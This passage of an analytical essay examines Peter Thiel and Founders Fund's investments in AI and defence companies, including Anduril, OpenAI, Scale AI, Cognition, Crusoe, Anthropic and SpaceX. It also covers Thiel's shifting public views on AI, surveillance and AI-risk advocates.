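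If both valuations include the new money, Anduril's older shares were worth about $56 billion in May 2026, so the $1 billion check from 2025 had grown on paper to roughly $1.8 billion in under a year. But Washington Technology's *Anduril hauls in $5B for Series H round* (2026) reports that the company's 2025 revenue was $2.2 billion, so investors paid about 28 times annual sales and are counting on much larger orders.

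The headline figures for those orders are maximums. In March 2026 the Army announced a contract with Anduril worth up to $20 billion over five to ten years. The contract consolidates roughly 120 to 130 existing deals, according to Mathews (2026), and the U.S. Army (2026) presented it mainly as a way to simplify buying and cut administrative costs. The first stage of the $1.8 billion contract is worth $162.8 million, about 9% of the maximum.

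### AI as a "communist" and military technology

While the firm was building up its stake in Anduril, Thiel was describing AI as a political danger. In a debate with LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman at Stanford on 31 January 2018, he said that "Crypto is libertarian and AI is communist," according to Stanford News' *At Stanford, first Cardinal Conversation spotlights technology, politics* (2018). CTOvision reports that he had just made the point in less ideological terms, saying "Crypto is decentralizing, AI is centralizing."

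He meant that AI depends on gathering huge amounts of data about people in one place, which suits a powerful state. In a 2019 speech quoted by Boing Boing (2019), he associated AI with surveillance and centralized databases, "the big eye of Sauron watching you at all times". The slogan fits mass surveillance better than AI in general, since anybody can now download a capable open model and run it privately.

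In *Good for Google, Bad for America*, published in the *New York Times* on 1 August 2019, Thiel (2019) wrote that "A.I. is a military technology." He argued that DeepMind was not clearly any closer to general AI, although it had lasted three times as long as the Manhattan Project. He wrote that existing AI was powerful because of its use in fairly mundane work such as computer vision and data analysis, which could give an army better intelligence or help it break into an enemy's computers. He accepted that the same tools had civilian uses.

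He then attacked Google. The company had opened an AI laboratory in Beijing in 2017, the same year the Chinese Communist Party adopted a principle that Thiel read as requiring all research done in China to be shared with the army. In 2018, after employees protested, Google said it would give up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI. Thiel called the two decisions together "shocking" and, at best, naive.

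His point about dual use is sound, and an engineer trained in Beijing might well go on to do military work. But he gave no example of anything the Chinese army had obtained from the laboratory, and Google described its work there as basic research. If Google published that research, the Chinese army could read it no matter where the laboratory was.

The month before, Thiel had gone much further and called Google "treasonous". *The question of 'patriotism' in U.S.-China tech collaboration* (Su, 2019) reports that Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin rejected the accusation, saying he and President Trump had found no evidence that Google was working with the Chinese government or military. It also notes that critics accused Thiel of stoking trade tensions for his own business advantage.

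Thiel had money at stake. The *Times* at first described him only as "an entrepreneur and investor". After Gizmodo complained in *New York Times Publishes Anti-Google Rant*, the paper added that he sat on the board of Facebook, one of Google's main competitors, and was chairman of Palantir, which had contracts with the Pentagon. Gizmodo had its own grievance, since Thiel had secretly paid for the lawsuit that bankrupted its former parent company, but its complaint was fair. Even the corrected note left out Founders Fund's stake in Anduril. This doesn't make Thiel's argument wrong, but he stood to gain if the Pentagon bought more AI and bought it from companies other than Google.

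### Who would use the tools

Thiel fears centralized power, yet he finances AI for armies and police, which could help someone centralize it. The columnist Ross Douthat raised this tension with him in June 2025, the month of the $1 billion investment in Anduril. Thiel had been arguing that a future tyrant, whom he called the Antichrist, would take over the world by talking constantly about existential risk and promising to stop dangerous technology. Douthat suggested that such a ruler might halt further progress but be delighted with what Palantir had already built. Thiel answered that there were many scenarios, and added, "I obviously don't think that that's what I'm doing."

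Douthat said he didn't think so either and moved on. *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, a hostile commentary in The Nerd Reich that reprints the exchange, says Thiel "easily sidesteps the question". That seems right, because Douthat had asked what somebody else might do with the tools, and Thiel replied about his own intentions.

Thiel's 2019 article suggests a better answer, that China will build military AI in any case, so the United States needs it too. That is a serious argument for deterrence, but it doesn't address what an American government might do with the same tools at home. McGrew had come closer to addressing this in 2012, when he told the class that Palantir worked with civil-liberties advocates and privacy lawyers to build safeguards into its software. Such safeguards can limit or record what a user does, but the customer still decides whom to investigate. Gizmodo reported in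 2019 that US immigration authorities had used Palantir's software in workplace raids and in operations that separated families at the Mexican border. Palantir has since accepted a $1 billion contract with the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the immigration police, according to The Nation (2026).

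## Stakes in the leading AI labs, 2015 to 2026

Thiel's involvement with OpenAI began with a promised donation when it launched as a nonprofit research laboratory in December 2015. Its founders announced that Thiel, Elon Musk, Reid Hoffman, Amazon's cloud business and several other donors had together committed $1 billion.

The figure was chosen partly for appearances. According to OpenAI, co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, and Musk wrote that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless". The nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

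It is unclear how much Thiel gave OpenAI, if anything. Brockman named him as a donor in an early email to the chief executive of Yahoo, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, which covers the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. But Brockman also wrote that he was giving $100,000 himself, and he never did. Thiel was not among the major donors named in trial testimony for 2018, when OpenAI raised just under $50 million. One of those named was Fidelity Charitable, which passes on gifts from people who can stay anonymous, so Thiel may still have given. The size of Musk's contribution is also in dispute. He used to put it at $100 million and later said $50 million, according to the headline of *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI* (2023).

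A donation to a nonprofit buys no shares, and Founders Fund got its stake in OpenAI later, after OpenAI had set up a company that could take investors' money. Founders Fund reportedly joined a sale of about $300 million of shares in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, and bought more in 2025 at a valuation of $300 billion. In March 2023, the firm had halved its eighth venture fund to about $900 million because of uncertain markets. According to the Wikipedia article *Founders Fund*, the cut was Thiel's idea. It reduced the money available for start-ups in general as the AI boom was beginning.

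### Scale AI, Cognition and Crusoe

Founders Fund also lists Scale AI and Cognition among its holdings. Scale pays people to label images and write the answers from which AI models learn. Cognition makes Devin, an agent that writes software. The firm backed Crusoe too, which builds data centers for AI. These are its main reported purchases:

| Company | Date | Size of round | Valuation | Founders Fund's part |
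|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | August 2019 | $100 million | over $1 billion | led |
| OpenAI | April 2023 | about $300 million | $27–29 billion | bought shares, amount undisclosed |
| Cognition | April 2024 | $175 million | $2 billion | led |
| Crusoe | December 2024 | $600 million | $2.8 billion | led |
| Cognition | September 2025 | $400 million | $10.2 billion | led |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | co-led, reportedly with $1.25 billion |

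Scale is probably one of the few AI holdings that have paid Founders Fund a lot of cash. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion, valuing it at about $29 billion, and most of the money went to existing shareholders. Founders Fund's share had probably shrunk since 2019.

In 2011, Gibney wrote that the components of intelligence mattered more in the near term than general AI. Scale, Cognition and Crusoe fit that recommendation better than Vicarious did, because each sells something customers want now. Scale and Crusoe can also do well whichever lab builds the best model, as long as the labs keep spending.

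### The Anthropic investment

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $30 billion in a round led by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and the investment firm Coatue. Founders Fund was one of five co-leads.

Founders Fund invested $1.25 billion in Anthropic, according to Shopifreaks' *Peter Thiel's Founders Fund raises $6B for its largest-ever fund* (2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. The article gives a valuation of $350 billion, which excludes the new money. The investment bought about 0.33% of the company at its $380 billion valuation after the round. It made up only about 4% of the round, a small share for a co-lead. The investment was still large by the firm's own standards, at 83 times the whole Vicarious round of August 2012 and about as much as all investors together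 put into the four Scale, Cognition and Crusoe rounds in the table.

Founders Fund's 2026 investment in Anthropic was its first direct one, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a site run by a Mexican university. Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a page from a marketplace for private shares, lists Founders Fund among dozens of backers of a May 2023 round that valued Anthropic at about $4.6 billion. Shares bought at that price would have been far more profitable than those bought in 2026. But the list is not a reliable record of who bought shares in that round, because it also includes FTX Ventures, whose parent company had gone bankrupt six months earlier.

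If the February 2026 purchase was its first, Founders Fund invested in Anthropic late. Anthropic sold shares at $56.09 in March 2025, $140.97 in September 2025 and $259.14 in February 2026. The same $1.25 billion would have bought 4.6 times as many shares at the March 2025 price. In his manifesto, Gibney had advised looking for companies that were unpopular and therefore cheap, but the February round had about forty named investors.

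The shares have done well since. Anthropic raised another $65 billion in May 2026 at $589.01 a share and a valuation of $965 billion, which would have made the stake worth about $2.8 billion. Forge doesn't list Founders Fund among the key investors in that round. Anthropic then listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion at $83 a share and passing the record that SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). (The share counts suggest that Anthropic had split its stock in between, so the $83 is not comparable with the earlier prices.)

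At the end of the first week, Anthropic was worth $1.6 trillion, including unexercised staff options, as Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*. About $130 billion of that was newly issued shares. The older shares had therefore risen in value by about half since May. If Founders Fund had kept all of its shares, they would be worth a little over $4 billion, more than three times what it paid nine months earlier.

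Anthropic's earlier investors did much better than Founders Fund. At least four venture firms stood to make ten times their money or more, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go*. Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed each held about $25 billion of stock at the listing price. The earlier investors had also taken more risk. Dina notes that investors at Bessemer, another early backer, warned in an April 2024 memo that they could lose some or all of their money if Anthropic missed its targets. By the time Founders Fund invested, Anthropic had annualized revenue of $14 billion.

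### Larger funds, and SpaceX

The Anthropic money came from a $4.6 billion growth fund that closed in 2025. Resilience Media's *Thiel’s Founders Fund Raises $4.6B for Defence-Focused Growth Deals Amid Market Slowdown* reported that rumors in late 2024 had put the fund at about $3 billion. Although that headline describes the deals as defence-focused, the fund put more into Anthropic than into the defence company Anduril, which received $1 billion. The two investments used almost half the fund, which backed only seven companies.

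Founders Fund had raised its next growth fund, of $6 billion, by May 2026, less than a year after the previous one. Bloomberg Law reported that this was the shortest gap between funds in the firm's history. Outside investors, including sovereign wealth funds, supplied $4.5 billion, and the firm's own people supplied the other $1.5 billion. Their contribution is stronger evidence of confidence than a press release, because a manager who invests only other people's money collects fees whether or not the investments succeed. But the fund will hold about a dozen companies, not all of them in AI, so the contribution shows confidence in the firm's choices as a whole rather than in AI specifically.

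Founders Fund's largest position is in SpaceX, which it first backed in about 2008. It invested about $600 million over nearly 20 years and ended up with about 3% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Founders Fund put $600M into SpaceX*. SpaceX listed in June 2026 at $135 a share and a valuation of nearly $1.8 trillion, so the stake was worth about $53 billion on paper. The headline of Roof's article in The Information, *SpaceX IPO Could Return More Than $60 Billion*, gave a higher figure. Large shareholders usually can't sell as soon as a company lists, and the firm has not publicly confirmed the size or cost of its holding.

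SpaceX has also been an AI company since February 2026, when it absorbed xAI, the lab that Musk founded in 2023. The terms reportedly valued xAI at $250 billion and the rest of SpaceX at $1 trillion. If AI still made up a fifth of SpaceX's value at the listing, Founders Fund's share of the AI business was worth almost $11 billion, several times its stake in Anthropic. The one-fifth figure is a rough guess, because SpaceX's share price covers its rockets, satellites and AI together. Founders Fund didn't choose most of this exposure, since it invested in SpaceX as a rocket company and Musk added the lab later.

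The portfolio companies also do business with one another. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, SpaceX's prospectus disclosed that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to use xAI's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis. Founders Fund's total investment in Anthropic happens to be the same amount.

Founders Fund owns stakes in three rival labs, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic closes $30B round at $350B valuation* (2026) describes this as betting on "category winners", which would mean the firm is backing several possible winners of one category. Thiel used to disapprove of that kind of hedging, but it is sensible when several labs are growing quickly and nobody knows which will stay ahead.

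### How large Thiel thinks AI is

In *Zero to One*, Thiel treated strong AI as a matter for the next century. By April 2024 he was much more impressed with the technology. He told the economist Tyler Cowen that month that AI looked much worse for "the math people than the word people", and that people had told him models would solve every problem in the US Math Olympiad, a contest for gifted school students, within three to five years.

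The prediction was right about the direction but greatly underestimated the speed. On 2 December 2026, just under three years after the conversation with Cowen, Anthropic published a proof, found by one of its models, that settled a problem about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. Mathematicians had been trying to solve it for decades.

In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat, Thiel called AI "more than a nothing burger" but less than a total transformation of society. His working assumption was that it was about as big as the internet in the late 1990s, which he said had added perhaps one percentage point a year to economic growth for 10 or 15 years. He thought AI might create some great companies, but he wasn't sure it would end the stagnation he had been describing since 2008. He still wanted people to pursue it because he saw so little else going on.

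Thiel also doubted that superintelligence would quickly solve everything else, as many people in Silicon Valley expect. He argued that the world already has plenty of clever people and that progress has been stuck for other reasons. In his 2012 Stanford class, by contrast, he talked about minds so far above ours that we could not follow their thinking. The two views can be reconciled, since a brilliant machine might still have to wait for a clinical trial or a building permit. But in 2012 he expected people to lose control of such a machine, in which case it would not need their approval.

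Investing in AI companies can make sense even on a modest forecast. The US economy produces about $30 trillion a year, and one extra percentage point of growth a year for a decade would raise annual output by about $3 trillion. If AI companies kept a tenth of that as profit, they would earn $300 billion a year, which could support several companies valued at $380 billion, as Anthropic was in February 2026. Thiel doesn't need to believe in superintelligence to think that was a fair price. But the comparison with the late 1990s is also a warning, because most people who bought internet shares at the top of that boom lost money, even though the internet turned out to be as important as its enthusiasts said.

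Thiel told Douthat that Musk had predicted a billion humanoid robots in the United States within ten years. Thiel said he answered that if this were true, Musk could stop worrying about the budget deficit, because growth would take care of it. Musk kept worrying, so Thiel concluded that he might not have thought the prediction through, might not expect the robots to change the economy that much, or might be quite unsure of the prediction.

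By the same test, the Anthropic purchase fits Thiel's stated view, that AI will produce some great companies, better than it fits a belief that superintelligence is close or that AI is a fad. An investor who was sure that superintelligence was close would probably have bought more than 0.33% of Anthropic for a growth fund, and sooner. One who thought AI was a fad would not have let a quarter of the fund go into a single lab. The purchase is still weak evidence of Thiel's beliefs, because the other partners had a say and a fund has limited money to invest.

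### The sale of Nvidia shares

In November 2025 a regulatory filing showed that Thiel Macro, Thiel's hedge fund, had sold all its shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, by the end of September. The 537,742 shares were worth about $100 million at the end-September price. Many commentators took the sale as a sign that Thiel expected the AI boom to end.

The filing doesn't show why Thiel Macro sold Nvidia shares. It lists only the fund's holdings of US-listed stocks on the last day of the quarter, and leaves out short positions and private companies. Thiel Macro might have expected Nvidia's price to fall. It might equally have been taking a profit or raising cash for something else, since it also sold most of its Tesla shares and shrank its reported portfolio by about two-thirds. In the same quarter it bought shares in Microsoft, which owned a large part of OpenAI and was spending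 heavily on data centers, which suggests that it wasn't trying to get out of AI.

Thiel Macro is also separate from Founders Fund. It trades public shares and can reverse a position within weeks, while a growth fund expects to hold private shares for years. Less than five months after the end of that quarter, Founders Fund invested more than twelve times as much in Anthropic as Thiel Macro's Nvidia shares had been worth. An investor can consistently consider a chipmaker's shares too expensive and a lab that rents its chips a good investment. The sale shows at most that Thiel Macro did not want to own Nvidia at that price.

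### Why back a lab that warns about AI?

Thiel has become more hostile to people who want to restrain AI. Late in 2023 he reportedly warned Altman about staff with ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously. He called them "programmed" and a threat to the company, according to *Peter Thiel on OpenAI*. In lectures in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025, he said that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science. One example he gave was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, an AI risk nonprofit that Thiel once funded.

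A few months later, Founders Fund bought a stake in Anthropic, the lab best known for warning about AI. The company says in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*). On 30 November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, the work of making a model do what people intend.

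Thiel objects to people who would stop the technology, and Anthropic is building it as fast as almost anyone, so the contradiction is smaller than it looks. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly. In his reading, the core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A six-week delay at one company is also much milder than a world government that bans research.

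Mowshowitz also reads the filing to mean that most of Anthropic's ideas for slowing down would have to apply across the whole industry. An industry-wide limit needs somebody to enforce it, and Thiel worries that fear of AI will produce such an authority. Yet his firm put $1.25 billion into Anthropic, which argues for common limits and now has enough money to get its arguments heard.

Anthropic's announcement of the February round quoted GIC and Coatue on why they had invested, but not Founders Fund. The simplest explanation for Founders Fund's investment is that the partners wanted a share of a fast-growing business. Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen from $1 billion to $14 billion in about a year, and the number of customers spending more than $1 million a year with it had risen from a dozen to more than 500 in two years. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, about 27 times its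 annualized revenue. Anduril's investors paid nearly the same multiple three months later, although Anthropic was growing much faster.

Sources disagree on whether Anthropic is profitable. Tangermann describes it as nowhere near profitable and reports a $42 billion loss for 2025. Mowshowitz calls it profitable and attributes its huge accounting losses to notes that became more expensive on paper as its share price rose. Mowshowitz's reading is more convincing because it separates cash flow from accounting losses. Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of 2026.

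The timing also supports the commercial explanation. Founders Fund waited until Anthropic had the revenue, which fits Singerman's account of how the firm chooses investments. An investor who admired Anthropic's caution could have bought in years earlier, and one who objected to it on principle would have stayed away. Thiel need not have been enthusiastic about the deal, but he at least did not veto it if the approval rules were still similar to those of 2020, which required every general partner to agree to a deal of this size.

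The stake gives Thiel almost no say in what Anthropic does. The company's founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the general vote, and a separate trust elects four of its seven directors (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). If Amodei delays another model, Founders Fund can object or, once it is allowed to, sell its shares.
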